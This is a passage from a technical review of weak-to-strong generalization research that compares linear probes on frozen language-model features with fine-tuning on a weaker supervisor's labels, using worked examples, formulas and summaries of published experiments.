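Lang and colleagues didn't train probes on these labels, but their results give the fine-tuning gains to compare a probe with. With GPT-2 as supervisor and cross-entropy as the loss, a probe that gained three points on every task would capture 23% of the fine-tuning gain on SciQ and about 300% on BoolQ. The share also depends on the loss used for fine-tuning. A probe that gained eight points on SciQ would capture 61% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, but only 46% of the gain with the confidence loss. On BoolQ with GPT-2,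 the confidence loss produced a student worse than its supervisor, so there was no fine-tuning gain to compare a probe with.

Chance also makes small gains harder to interpret. If a student and its supervisor give different answers to 200 of 1,000 test questions, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a measured gain of one point could easily be due to chance.

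Adding up each method's gains across datasets before dividing the probe's total by fine-tuning's is safer than averaging the shares from each dataset. If the probe gains 6 points and fine-tuning 12 on one dataset, and they gain 1 and 0.5 on another, the totals are 7 and 12.5, a share of 0.56. The shares on the two datasets are 0.5 and 2, and their average of 1.25 makes the probe look like the better method.

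### Readout loss and label loss

In the invented example, the weak-label probe scores 14 points less than ground-truth fine-tuning. The ground-truth probe divides this distance into two parts:

$$\underbrace{80-66}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{(80-70)}_{\text{readout loss}}+\underbrace{(70-66)}_{\text{label loss}}=10+4$$

The readout loss is the performance lost by using only a linear readout of frozen features, even with perfect labels. The label loss is the additional performance lost by training that readout on the supervisor's answers instead.

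Fine-tuning has a label loss as well, here $80-72=8$ points, twice the probe's. Fine-tuning's lead over the probe is then

$$\text{readout loss}-\big(\text{fine-tuning's label loss}-\text{probe's label loss}\big)=10-(8-4)=6$$

Fine-tuning beats the probe by ten points with perfect labels but by only six with weak ones. If weak labels had lowered fine-tuning's score by 14 points instead of 8, it would have scored 66%, the same as the probe. The probe's share of the gain would then be 1, even though with perfect labels the probe would still score ten points below fine-tuning. A high share is therefore weak evidence that the competence was already linearly readable, unless the readout loss is also small.

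The split depends on the order of the steps. Switching to a probe first and to weak labels second gives $10+4$, while the reverse order gives $8+6$. The probe-first order suits the dispute better because its ten points depend only on the pretrained features and the true labels. In the reverse order, the six points come from comparing those features with features that weak-label training has already altered.

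For squared loss, Li and Cai prove a version in which each part has a precise meaning. If the student is an unpenalised linear readout with unlimited data, then

$$\text{student's error}=\underbrace{\|f-Pf\|^2}_{\text{readout}}+\underbrace{\|Pe\|^2}_{\text{labels}}$$

where $f$ is the truth, $e$ is the supervisor's error, and $P$ keeps only the part of a function that the frozen features can express. The first term is the error that remains with perfect labels. It measures distance from the truth and not from a fine-tuned model, so it corresponds to the readout loss only if fine-tuning on true labels would be nearly perfect.

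One of their examples has three independent inputs $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The student's features are $u$ and $z$. The supervisor outputs $2u+z+v$, so the student learns $2u+z$. Li and Cai consider two possible truths:

| Truth | Readout term | Label term | Student's error | Supervisor's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12u+v$ | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
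| $-\tfrac12u-v$ | 1 | 7.25 | 8.25 | 11.25 |

The two rows differ only in the truth, so a researcher can't work out the split without some true labels.

With a penalty on the weights, the two terms no longer add up so simply. Suppose the penalty shrinks everything the student learns to 0.8 of its size, and the supervisor's labels are 1.25 times the true values. A student trained on the weak labels then recovers the true values exactly, since $0.8\times1.25=1$, while a student trained on true labels recovers only 0.8 of them, so the label loss is negative. Most probes on language models use a penalty or stop early, so if a weak-label probe slightly beats a ground-truth probe, the result is not necessarily a mistake.

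### What the published experiments measured

Few experiments contain all the quantities that these measures need.

| Experiment | Same weak labels for probe and fine-tuning? | Missing quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, five conditions | apparently | printed accuracies for the supervisor and both weak-label students |
| Burns and colleagues, probes on language tasks | no | fine-tuning on the probes' weak labels |
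| Burns and colleagues, image probes | no fine-tuned student | both fine-tuning accuracies |
| Xue and colleagues | no strong model with both methods | the other method for each strong model |
| EleutherAI | yes | a ground-truth probe and printed results for each dataset |

The five-condition comparison comes closest to a full set of figures, but we can compute only the readout loss from what it prints, which is ten points (82% minus 72%). A readout loss of that size can substantially limit the share of the gain that a probe captures. For example, if weak-label fine-tuning had reached 76% with a supervisor at 64%, a probe that lost nothing to the weak labels would still have scored 72%, capturing only two-thirds of the gain (8 of 12 points). For the image probes, we can compute the label loss but not the readout loss.

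### EleutherAI's comparison

The clearest comparison on identical labels is EleutherAI's replication, which used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the strong model. The post describing it is undated but almost certainly from 2024. Meta released Llama 3 8B in April of that year, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) fine-tunes strong models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on weak labels, following the setup of a 2024 open-model reproduction that is probably this one. Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B are both small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are best treated as historical.

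EleutherAI started with 25 datasets, most of them from the original experiments, and dropped the four with near-perfect scores. It fine-tuned the student using LoRA with rank 8, so each correction to a weight matrix was the product of two thin matrices, one with eight columns and the other with eight rows. The student trained for three passes over the data, with early stopping at the point where its ranking of held-out examples best matched their weak labels. It beat its supervisor on all 21 remaining datasets.

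Two kinds of probe were trained on the same weak labels, using activations from layer 16 of 32. The first was logistic regression with an L2 penalty of 0.01. The second was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which averages the weak labels of the 50 training examples whose activations are most similar to those of a new input. Because the second probe isn't linear, it can succeed where right and wrong answers form clusters that no flat boundary can separate.

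Both probes did worse than the fine-tuned student on many datasets and better on a few. EleutherAI shows the results for individual datasets only in plots, and cut some extremely low PGRs off the graph. The probes with those scores presumably did worse than their own supervisor, though if the gap between supervisor and ceiling was small, the PGR would exaggerate the shortfall.

The post doesn't mention a probe trained on ground-truth labels, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) seems to be measured against the same ceiling for probes and fine-tuning, namely the strong model fine-tuned on ground-truth labels. If so, dividing the probe's PGR by fine-tuning's PGR gives the share of fine-tuning's AUC gain that the probe captures. On many datasets that share was well below 1. Without a ground-truth probe, we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the linear readout and how much came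 from the weak labels. A probe with a PGR of 0.30 might have reached its own limit, or it might have failed to use most of the information in layer 16.

ROC AUC measures only ranking, so it also ignores errors in a classifier's threshold between "yes" and "no". If a probe gives two correct statements scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and two incorrect ones 0.7 and 0.6, its AUC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it labels all four correct and its accuracy is only 50%. A supervisor that labels too many statements correct could shift a student's threshold like this without changing the AUC. The probes' poor results therefore come from the direction they learned, and accuracy could have made them look worse or better relative to fine-tuning.

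The comparison may slightly favour fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned student used a confidence loss by default and the probes didn't. This loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant ($p=0.135$). The choice of loss is unlikely to explain why some probes failed completely.

### The sweep over layers and penalties

A badly chosen layer or penalty could also make a probe look weak, so EleutherAI varied both, along with the number of neighbours. No combination was clearly better than the original, although middle layers did slightly better. When logistic regression worked at all, it did best with a penalty near 0.01. The nearest-neighbour probe improved with more than 50 neighbours on some datasets, but on most it got steadily worse.

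EleutherAI judged these settings by comparing the probes' AUC with that of the weak labels, which requires true answers. Choosing settings with true answers can only make the probes look better, and they still did poorly, so the sweep makes bad settings a less likely explanation. It doesn't rule out that a probe that combines several layers or uses a different loss would do better.

The sweep also gives some evidence about why weak-to-strong training works. EleutherAI compares pretraining to a prior belief. The weak labels fit the supervisor's rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but pretraining biases the strong model toward the truth. Raising the penalty, or averaging over more neighbours, makes a probe depend more on the most prominent features of the activations. If the truth were the most prominent feature, a moderate increase should have helped on most datasets, but it usually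 hurt the nearest-neighbour probe. This counts somewhat against the truth being most prominent, though averaging over too many neighbours blurs any concept, prominent or not.

### Using probes to clean the labels

EleutherAI tested whether a probe that classifies poorly could still help find bad labels. It removed the tenth of the training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label, then fine-tuned the student on the rest. It tried both probes and TopoFilter, a method that keeps examples whose labels match those of a large connected group of neighbours. On seven datasets, TopoFilter's first step alone removed more than a tenth of the data. None of the filters consistently improved on ordinary weak-label fine-tuning.

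Filtering out the weak labels that the probe disagrees with may improve the data only slightly. When a probe and a supervisor disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so if they are equally accurate on the training questions, each is right in half of their disagreements. Suppose that 30% of the weak labels are wrong and that the filter removes a tenth of the data, half of it wrongly labelled. The error rate then falls to 28% (25 errors in every 90 labels). The student has lost a tenth of its examples for this two-point improvement, and many of the lost examples were correctly labelled but hard for the probe.

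EleutherAI also replaced the weak labels with the probe's predictions on the same examples and fine-tuned the student on those. This kept all the data but didn't consistently help either. A probe that fits its training labels closely mostly returns the same labels. A heavily regularised probe changes more of them, but its mistakes follow a simple pattern in the strong model's activations, which may make them especially easy for the student to learn.

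Lang and colleagues got a small benefit from gentler relabelling. They kept 90% of each doubtful weak label and took the other 10% from a weighted average of the labels on questions with similar final-layer activations. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, removing this step lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points on the three tasks. However, some of the labels in the average were the strong model's own answers, used where a separate classifier rated them likely to be right. That classifier was trained on true labels from another science dataset, so the method had help that EleutherAI's probes did not.

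In another experiment, without probes, EleutherAI had the fine-tuned student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. EleutherAI concludes from all these failures that ordinary weak-label fine-tuning may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. This inference is weak, because the failures show only that these particular methods didn't find more. The usual way to test how much remains is to measure the gap between the student and the strong ceiling. EleutherAI also warns that the negative results may not carry over to larger models and that results differed greatly between datasets.

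### Later comparisons

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report accuracy for both a probe and a fully fine-tuned language model trained on the same weak labels. Lang and colleagues report results only for the fine-tuned model. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports accuracy for a linear head on frozen models of about seven billion parameters, but not for a student whose inner weights were also trained. The share of the gain that a probe captures in current large models is therefore unknown.

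The nearest later comparison is *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), which trained several kinds of student on labels from a smaller image classifier. The task was to recognise 345 kinds of object in six visual styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings. Every student kept CLIP's own weights frozen.

One student was an ordinary linear probe on the image features. Another used prompt tuning, which learns a few vectors to place in front of each class name in CLIP's text encoder and then picks the class whose text best matches the image. The authors' own method learns one vector for each class directly, starting from CLIP's encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". For the first two they tried ordinary cross-entropy and a distillation loss, which trains the student on the supervisor's softened probabilities.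 Averages over the six styles are as follows:

| Student | Accuracy | Gain over supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, cross-entropy | 57.7% | −0.8 |
| Linear probe, distillation | 61.1% | 2.6 |
| Prompt tuning, cross-entropy | 55.4% | −3.1 |
| Prompt tuning, distillation | 60.8% | 2.4 |
| Class vectors that start from text | 64.7% | 6.3 |

The supervisor averaged 58.5% and the strong ceiling 66.5%. The ceiling also appears to come from one of these frozen methods, so the experiment doesn't measure the readout loss.

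The gain can depend heavily on how the probe is fitted. Apart from a rescaling of the vectors, all five students compare the same fixed image features with one vector per class, so each is a linear readout. Yet their gains range from −3.1 to 6.3 points. If Li and colleagues had used only cross-entropy, they would have found no average gain from frozen features. The best student also had information that the weak labels didn't contain, because CLIP had learned from captions what the class names mean, so some of its 6.3 points may have little to do with the supervisor.

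The gain also depended heavily on which of five supervisors Li and colleagues used on the clip-art images. The linear probe with cross-entropy gained 10.9 points over the weakest supervisor, which was 51.3% accurate, and almost nothing over the strongest, which was 69.5% accurate. From the weakest to the strongest, the supervisor's accuracy rose by 18 points but the probe's rose by only 7. The share of the fine-tuning gain that the probe captures will therefore differ between supervisors, unless the gain from fine-tuning shrinks in the same proportion.

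## Whether the shortfall lies in the features or in the readout

Label errors can't explain the ten-point gap that Burns and colleagues found between the ground-truth probe and ground-truth fine-tuning. Either the pretrained model lacks a feature that the task needs, or it has the feature and the probe failed to extract it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations because the only probe used was a linear classifier on the final activations.

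### Ways a probe can miss a feature

A standard probe uses one layer and one token and can draw only one flat boundary. A researcher can relax these limits one at a time while keeping the model frozen, and check whether accuracy with true labels rises.

| Change to the probe | What a clear rise in accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| Another layer | the feature is easier to read elsewhere in the network |
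| Another token, or several tokens | the model holds the information at a different position |
| A stronger penalty | the probe was overfitting |
| More labelled examples | the probe had too few labels to find the right direction |
| Several layers together | different layers hold different parts of the answer |
| A nonlinear readout | the information has a nonlinear form, or the readout has learned to compute the answer |

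If none of these changes closes the gap, it becomes more likely that fine-tuning builds something new, though some untried readout might still succeed.

Probing other layers would also show whether a middle layer of the original model already gives the 78% that the final layer reached only after weak-label fine-tuning. The best layer should be chosen on separate labelled examples, because the highest of 32 scores is partly due to chance. Combining layers makes overfitting easier. With 32 layers of 4,096 entries each, the probe has 131,072 weights to fit, often more than the number of training examples.

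Prompting the model is another way to check whether it has the knowledge a probe needs. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and kept only emails that the model classified correctly when given a few-shot prompt. If a probe gets one of these emails wrong, the model has the knowledge, so the fault lies in where or how the probe reads it. However, a wrong answer to the prompt doesn't show that the knowledge is missing, because a model can represent the answer without giving it.

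Tyagi and Heimersheim's main experiment shows how much a shortage of labels can matter. With only 1 to 10 spam emails, training on 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equally small number raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045. On a test of honesty, the gain was 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives added almost nothing. Weak-to-strong experiments usually have balanced classes and thousands of labels, so this shortage is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. Tyagi and Heimersheim used the datasets' own labels, not a weaker model's, and they probed only one layer per model.

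### Combining tokens

Many probes use the whole text instead of the last token. If $a_s$ is the activation vector at token $s$ and the text has $S$ tokens, a mean-pooled linear probe computes

$$\text{score}=\theta\cdot\Big(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}a_s\Big)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\theta\cdot a_s$$

so averaging the vectors first or the scores afterwards gives the same result. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats this as the simplest case of a general design, which transforms the activations at each token and then aggregates them into one score.

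Averaging dilutes a signal that occurs at a single token. If one token in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05. A last-token probe misses the signal altogether unless the model has passed it along to the end of the text. An attention probe instead learns which tokens to weight:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\alpha_s\,(\theta_v\cdot a_s),\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{e^{\theta_q\cdot a_s}}{\sum_{r=1}^{S} e^{\theta_q\cdot a_r}}$$

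The direction $\theta_q$ determines each token's weight, and $\theta_v$ extracts the content. If $\theta_q\cdot a_s$ is 7 at the important token and 0 at the others, that token gets about 92% of the weight and the score is 4.6. The weights depend on the activations, so the readout as a whole is no longer linear.

The type of probe can make a large difference. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which studies what models believe while they write out their reasoning, an attention probe predicted the model's own final answer with 87.98% accuracy, while a linear probe reached 31.85%, only slightly better than chance. Both probes used the same learning rate, penalty and number of training passes. These settings may have suited the linear probe badly, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 56-point gap.

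Other tasks show no such advantage. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes on two safety datasets. With ordinary activations, attention probes performed about as well as linear probes with mean pooling. When the probes were instead given each activation's distances from 600 reference examples, the attention probes did worse, especially on long texts, and stronger regularization didn't close the gap. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), two nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones at telling poetry from prose. The paper concludes that the signal is linearly accessible, though its classifiers used the model's attention patterns rather than its activation vectors.

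None of these is a weak-to-strong experiment. They suggest that a linear probe can badly underestimate what a model represents on some tasks, but they don't show how often this happens on the tasks where researchers compare probes with fine-tuning on weak labels.

### When the readout computes the answer

A better score from a nonlinear readout is hard to interpret. In the earlier example, where the answer is "yes" when two activation entries agree, a small neural network can learn to multiply the entries and get every question right. It would do equally well on the same two numbers taken directly from the input. Its success shows that the activations contain the information needed to compute the answer, but the readout may have learned how to combine that information from the labels.

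As a control, *Reasoning Theater* trained the same attention probe on random labels. This probe predicted the final answer with 28.24% accuracy, no better than chance, and the paper takes this as evidence that its probes read out information instead of doing extra computation. But random labels teach a probe nothing about the task, so even one powerful enough to solve the problems by itself would have failed. Training the same probe on true labels, but with activations from the first layer or from an untrained copy of the model, would be more informative. The difference between its accuracy and the original probe's would give some idea of how much the trained network's processing contributes.

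A readout that can fit the true labels better can often fit the weak supervisor's mistakes better too. For example, a nonlinear readout might raise accuracy from 72% to 78% when trained on true labels but gain nothing when trained on weak ones. EleutherAI's nonlinear nearest-neighbour probe still trailed fine-tuning on many datasets, and trying other layers and penalties helped little.

### New combinations of concepts

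A linear probe can fail even when every concept has its own direction in activation space. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) distinguish concepts that are linearly represented, meaning that each adds a fixed vector to the activations, from concepts that are linearly accessible, meaning that a linear rule can recover them. A concept can be linearly represented but not linearly accessible when a model represents more concepts than its activation vectors have entries, which is called superposition.

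A small example has three concepts with strengths between 0 and 1, and activation vectors with two entries. Concept 1 adds its strength times $(1,0)$, concept 2 adds its strength times $(0,1)$, and concept 3 adds its strength times $(-1,-1)$. At most two concepts are active at once, and the task is to say whether concept 1 is stronger than 0.5. If every training example contains either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, the rule "the first entry is above 0.5" makes no mistakes on the training data.

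At test time concepts 1 and 3 occur together, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. The activation vector is $(0.1,-0.8)$, and the probe wrongly outputs "no" because concept 3 has cancelled most of concept 1. The vector still contains the information needed for the right answer, since only concepts 1 and 3 together could have produced it, and subtracting the second entry from the first gives concept 1's strength, 0.9. Recovering this information requires working out which concepts are active before calculating their strengths, and no single flat boundary can do that for all three pairs.

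Barin-Pacela and colleagues created larger versions of this problem with synthetic data. The linear probe was 83% accurate on combinations absent from training. For each activation vector, sparse coding searches for the few concept directions that add up to it. It reached 92% when it learned the directions from data and about 97% when given the true ones. The learned version beat the probe with up to 500 concepts but fell behind it with many more, because it could no longer learn the directions well.

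Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the same decomposition, but they use a trained encoder to identify the active concepts in one pass instead of searching afresh for each input. Their outputs gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations. Results were much closer together on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, where average accuracy across eight text-classification datasets was 95.79% for sparse coding, 95.62% for a linear probe on raw activations and 94.63% for a sparse autoencoder. These tests used ordinary held-out text because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural language, so the failure on new combinations has been shown only on synthetic data.

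Barin-Pacela and colleagues also estimate that, with a million concepts and 100 of them active at a time, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A language model's activation vectors typically have 4,096. These are rough scaling estimates that set unknown constants to 1, and they concern recovering all the concepts, whereas a probe needs only one.

The labels in all these experiments were correct and the comparison didn't include fine-tuning, but the result still matters for both sides of the dispute. A probe can score low because concepts that the model does represent interfere with each other. A high score may also depend on which concepts happened to occur together in training, and testing on questions from the same source won't reveal this.

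### Fine-tuning as a linear readout

Changing the probe treats reading out features and learning new ones as separate activities. A standard approximation makes them look much more alike. Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's weights and $\theta_0$ for their pretrained values. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the output for an input $x$ is

$$f(x;\theta)\;\approx\;f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

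The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ has one entry for every weight, which measures how fast the output changes as that weight changes. The pretrained model determines this gradient for each input, so it can serve as a feature vector. Fine-tuning then amounts to fitting one coefficient for each gradient feature, as a probe fits one for each activation.

For a model whose output is $w\cdot h(x)$, with final weights $w$ and inner weights $W$, the formula becomes

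$$f(x)\;\approx\;\underbrace{(w_0+\Delta w)\cdot h_0(x)}_{\text{last-layer probe}}\;+\;\underbrace{w_0^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta W}_{\text{inner layers}}$$

where the subscript 0 marks pretrained values and $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the inner weights. A last-layer probe uses only the first part. The second part draws on every other layer, which fits with the finding by Xue and colleagues that activations from all layers predicted the results of full fine-tuning better than last-layer ones did.

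For example, a two-layer network might have two inputs, one hidden unit $h=u_1x_1+u_2x_2$, and output $wh$. If pretraining leaves $u_1=1$, $u_2=0$ and $w=1$, then $h=x_1$. If the right answer is $x_2$, no probe on $h$ can recover it. But the gradient of the output with respect to $u_2$ is $wx_2=x_2$, so fine-tuning can use $x_2$ as a feature by changing $u_2$.

The same example shows when the approximation breaks down. If training raises $w$ by $a$ and $u_2$ by $b$, the output is

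$$(1+a)(x_1+b\,x_2)=x_1+a\,x_1+b\,x_2+ab\,x_2$$

and the approximation leaves out the last term. With $a=b=0.1$, the true coefficient of $x_2$ is 0.11 and the approximate one is 0.10. With $a=b=1$, the true coefficient is 2 and the approximate one is 1.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuned language models stay within this range. Their test requires the linear formula to describe each change in the output and the gradient features to stay nearly the same during training. Across 14 language tasks, fitting the gradient features worked well only with a meaningful prompt, such as one that ends a film review with "It was" and lets the model choose between "great" and "terrible". The task then resembles what the model did in pretraining, so small weight changes can be enough. Gradient features didn't give good results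 when training started from a new classification layer, even though they first fitted that layer as a linear probe.

*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) cites earlier work on images in which a linear fit to gradient features came within six points of fine-tuning. The paper treats that match as close enough to use such a fit in place of fine-tuning when tracing a model's predictions to its training examples. That match may be too rough for the present question, since an error of six points would be large when the whole gap between probing and fine-tuning is ten.

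Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, instead make fine-tuning more linear by adding a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the distance from the pretrained weights. With squared loss, they prove that after training for time $t$

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\;\le\;2L\,\|f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\|\;\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, and $L$ limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights. However long training runs, the last factor stays below $1/\lambda$. Without the penalty it becomes $t$, and the limit on the distance keeps growing. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning isn't always linear, and that too strong a penalty can make the fine-tuned model worse. The theorem covers any labels, but weak labels may strain the approximation. Where they contradict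 a pretrained model that was right, they increase the starting error $\|f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\|$, and fitting them may take the weights further from their pretrained values.

If the approximation holds, a last-layer probe falls short because it can use only a few thousand of the pretrained features, while fine-tuning can use billions. That seems to favour the view that the competence was already there, but finding an answer among billions of gradient features is much weaker evidence that the model knew it than finding it in one layer's activations. In the two-layer example, the useful gradient feature was the input $x_2$, which the pretrained model ignored. Untrained networks also have gradient features, and very wide ones can learn a task from them.

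The six-point gain from weak-label fine-tuning doesn't show whether the approximation held in that experiment, because even a small weight change alters the activations, and a new probe can use the difference.

### Probing first and fine-tuning afterwards

In the formula for the two parts, the starting readout $w_0$ multiplies the contribution of the inner layers. A badly chosen readout therefore affects how fine-tuning changes the features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse this in a two-layer linear network with output $v\cdot Bx$, where $B$ produces the features and $v$ is the last layer, or head. For squared loss on training inputs $X$ with labels $Y$, the gradient for the features is

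$$\nabla_B L=-2\,v\,(Y-XB^{\top}v)^{\top}X$$

Every row of this matrix is a combination of training inputs, so training changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data. A randomly initialized head starts with large errors, so the features change a lot while the head is still adjusting. The finished head fits these changed features but not the features in other directions, which training left as they were.

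Suppose the true output is $x_1+x_2$ and pretraining has learned this sum as its single feature, so the correct head is $v=1$. All the training inputs have $x_2=0$, and the head starts at 3. If we train the head and the feature together by gradient descent in very small steps, we end with a head of about 2.85 and the feature $0.35x_1+x_2$. The output is correct on every training input, because $2.85\times0.35\approx1$, but on the new input $(0,1)$ the output is 2.85 instead of 1. If we freeze the feature and fit the head first, we get $v=1$, which is right for both kinds of input, so later fine-tuning has no error to correct.

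Kumar and colleagues tested this two-step method on image classifiers trained with true labels. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten others with different kinds of images, for example training on sketches and testing on photographs or paintings.

| Method | Same kind of images | Different kind of images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

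Ordinary fine-tuning was about two points more accurate than the probe on familiar images but about seven points less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Training a probe first and then fine-tuning kept the advantage on familiar images and beat both methods on unfamiliar ones. Even when stopped at the best point for unfamiliar images, ordinary fine-tuning reached 61.3% on them, compared with 67.1% for a probe selected in the same way.

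Measurements of the features also support the explanation. On a dataset of animal photographs, ordinary fine-tuning moved the activations of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Training a probe before fine-tuning reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. The theory depends on good pretrained features, and with a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning could beat the probe on unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones.

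Burns and colleagues tried the same two steps with weak labels and got no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, though they caution that they didn't fully tune every method. Their test questions came from the same datasets as their training questions, and in that setting Kumar and colleagues gained only 0.6 points over fine-tuning. Weak labels also undermine the first step, since the probe learns some of the supervisor's errors. In the example above, if the weak labels were three times too large, probing first would set the head to 3.

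Burns and colleagues found no significant benefit from LoRA or stronger weight decay. These results don't directly test whether keeping fine-tuning close to linear would help, because ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than their pretrained values.

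## What linear decodability shows about what a model knows

If a weak-label probe gains as much as fine-tuning does on some task, the competence may already have been in the pretrained features, but the result does not prove it. The probe is itself a classifier with thousands of weights, so a high score is consistent with several conclusions about the model that produced the activations.

### Three claims about knowledge

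The weakest claim is that the activations carry the information needed for the answer. A stronger claim is that the model has computed the answer, so the probe only has to read it. The strongest is that the model also uses that answer to produce its output.

A linear probe can classify text correctly from a layer that carries the relevant information but has not computed the answer. Suppose a layer has separate directions for the words "moving", "funny", "dull" and "predictable", and records only which of them occur in a film review. A probe can classify many reviews correctly by adding the first two and subtracting the last two, but the verdict is computed by the probe's weights, not the layer. A model may also compute an answer without using it. For example, a model that has learned to repeat a popular misconception may compute the right answer in a middle layer and still output the misconception.

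| Claim about the strong model | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The activations carry the information | A probe does better than chance on new questions |
| The model has computed the answer | The probe also does much better than the same probe on an untrained network or on plain word counts, and it still works on kinds of questions absent from its training |
| The model uses the answer | Changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's own output as expected |

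A weak-label probe that beats its supervisor supports the first claim but little else, because the gain could come from averaging out label errors, even with features as simple as the word list. The dispute about frozen features is mostly about the second claim.

### Controls for what the probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed a test to detect when a probe learns a task from the labels instead of reading it from the model. For tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, they built a control by giving every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag, the same wherever the word occurred. No model could have learned these tags in pretraining, so a probe that does well on them must have memorised which word goes with which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

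Because these arbitrary labels recur, a probe can learn them, which it couldn't do with the random labels in *Reasoning Theater*.

A researcher can adapt the control to weak labels by running the whole weak-to-strong experiment on an arbitrary task. Suppose the questions cover 400 subjects, such as volcanoes and enzymes, and each subject comes up many times. The researcher tosses a coin once per subject and uses the result as the "true" answer to every question about it. The researcher then trains a small model on these answers, using so few examples from the first half of the data that it gets only 70% of new questions right. The small model then labels the second half for the student probe.

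Two more baselines use the real weak labels but change the features. One is an untrained copy of the strong model with random weights, and the other simply counts the words in each question. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Features for the student probe | Task | Weak supervisor | Student probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained activations | real | 70% | 79% |
| Pretrained activations | coin tosses | 70% | 73% |
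| Untrained activations | real | 70% | 66% |
| Word counts | real | 70% | 72% |

The selectivity is six points (79 minus 73). The probe gained three points on a task the model cannot have learned in pretraining, so the training procedure might account for about a third of the nine-point gain on the real task. Using word counts, without any neural network, gained two points. These two gains may overlap, so subtracting both from the nine points would be wrong. The untrained copy did worse than the supervisor, which suggests that the strong model's size and architecture don't produce the gain by themselves.

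If word counts had also reached 79%, the activations would still contain the information, but the result would not be evidence that the strong model had worked anything out. The coin-toss control also has a weakness, because its supervisor's mistakes probably cluster on subjects that were rare in its training data, while a real supervisor's mistakes may follow a quite different pattern that is easier or harder for the student to copy.

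### Weak-to-strong gains during pretraining

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during pretraining, provide baselines between an untrained network and the finished model. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two language models with publicly released training histories. The supervisors were small models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B.

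The two tasks were to predict which of two replies people or AI raters had preferred. One used a helpfulness dataset (HH-RLHF) and the other a harmlessness dataset (CAI-Harmless). Each task had 4,000 examples for training on true labels, 4,000 for weak labels and 4,000 for testing. The students trained on the weak labels for one epoch, and their accuracy is the average over five random seeds.

Students built on early checkpoints did poorly, with essentially no weak-to-strong gain for roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints. At later checkpoints, accuracy rose above the supervisor's and then fluctuated around a plateau. The pattern was similar for both models and both tasks. The paper calls this a phase transition but also describes the improvement as progressive, so "abrupt" may be too strong.

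This is good evidence that on these two tasks the gain isn't something that any large network gets from averaging out label errors. The early and later checkpoints had the same architecture and weak labels, and differed only in how much pretraining they had.

The paper also trained ground-truth probes on each checkpoint and compared their final-layer accuracy with the accuracy of the weak-to-strong students. It used the checkpoint's evaluation loss, a standard measure of pretraining progress, as a rival predictor. The comparison with probe accuracy covers the first 50 checkpoints. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight line accounts for, and Spearman's coefficient measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. Lower loss is better, so the Spearman coefficients for loss are negative.

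| Model and task | Probe accuracy: $R^2$ | Probe accuracy: Spearman | Evaluation loss: $R^2$ | Evaluation loss: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.51 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 | −0.62 |
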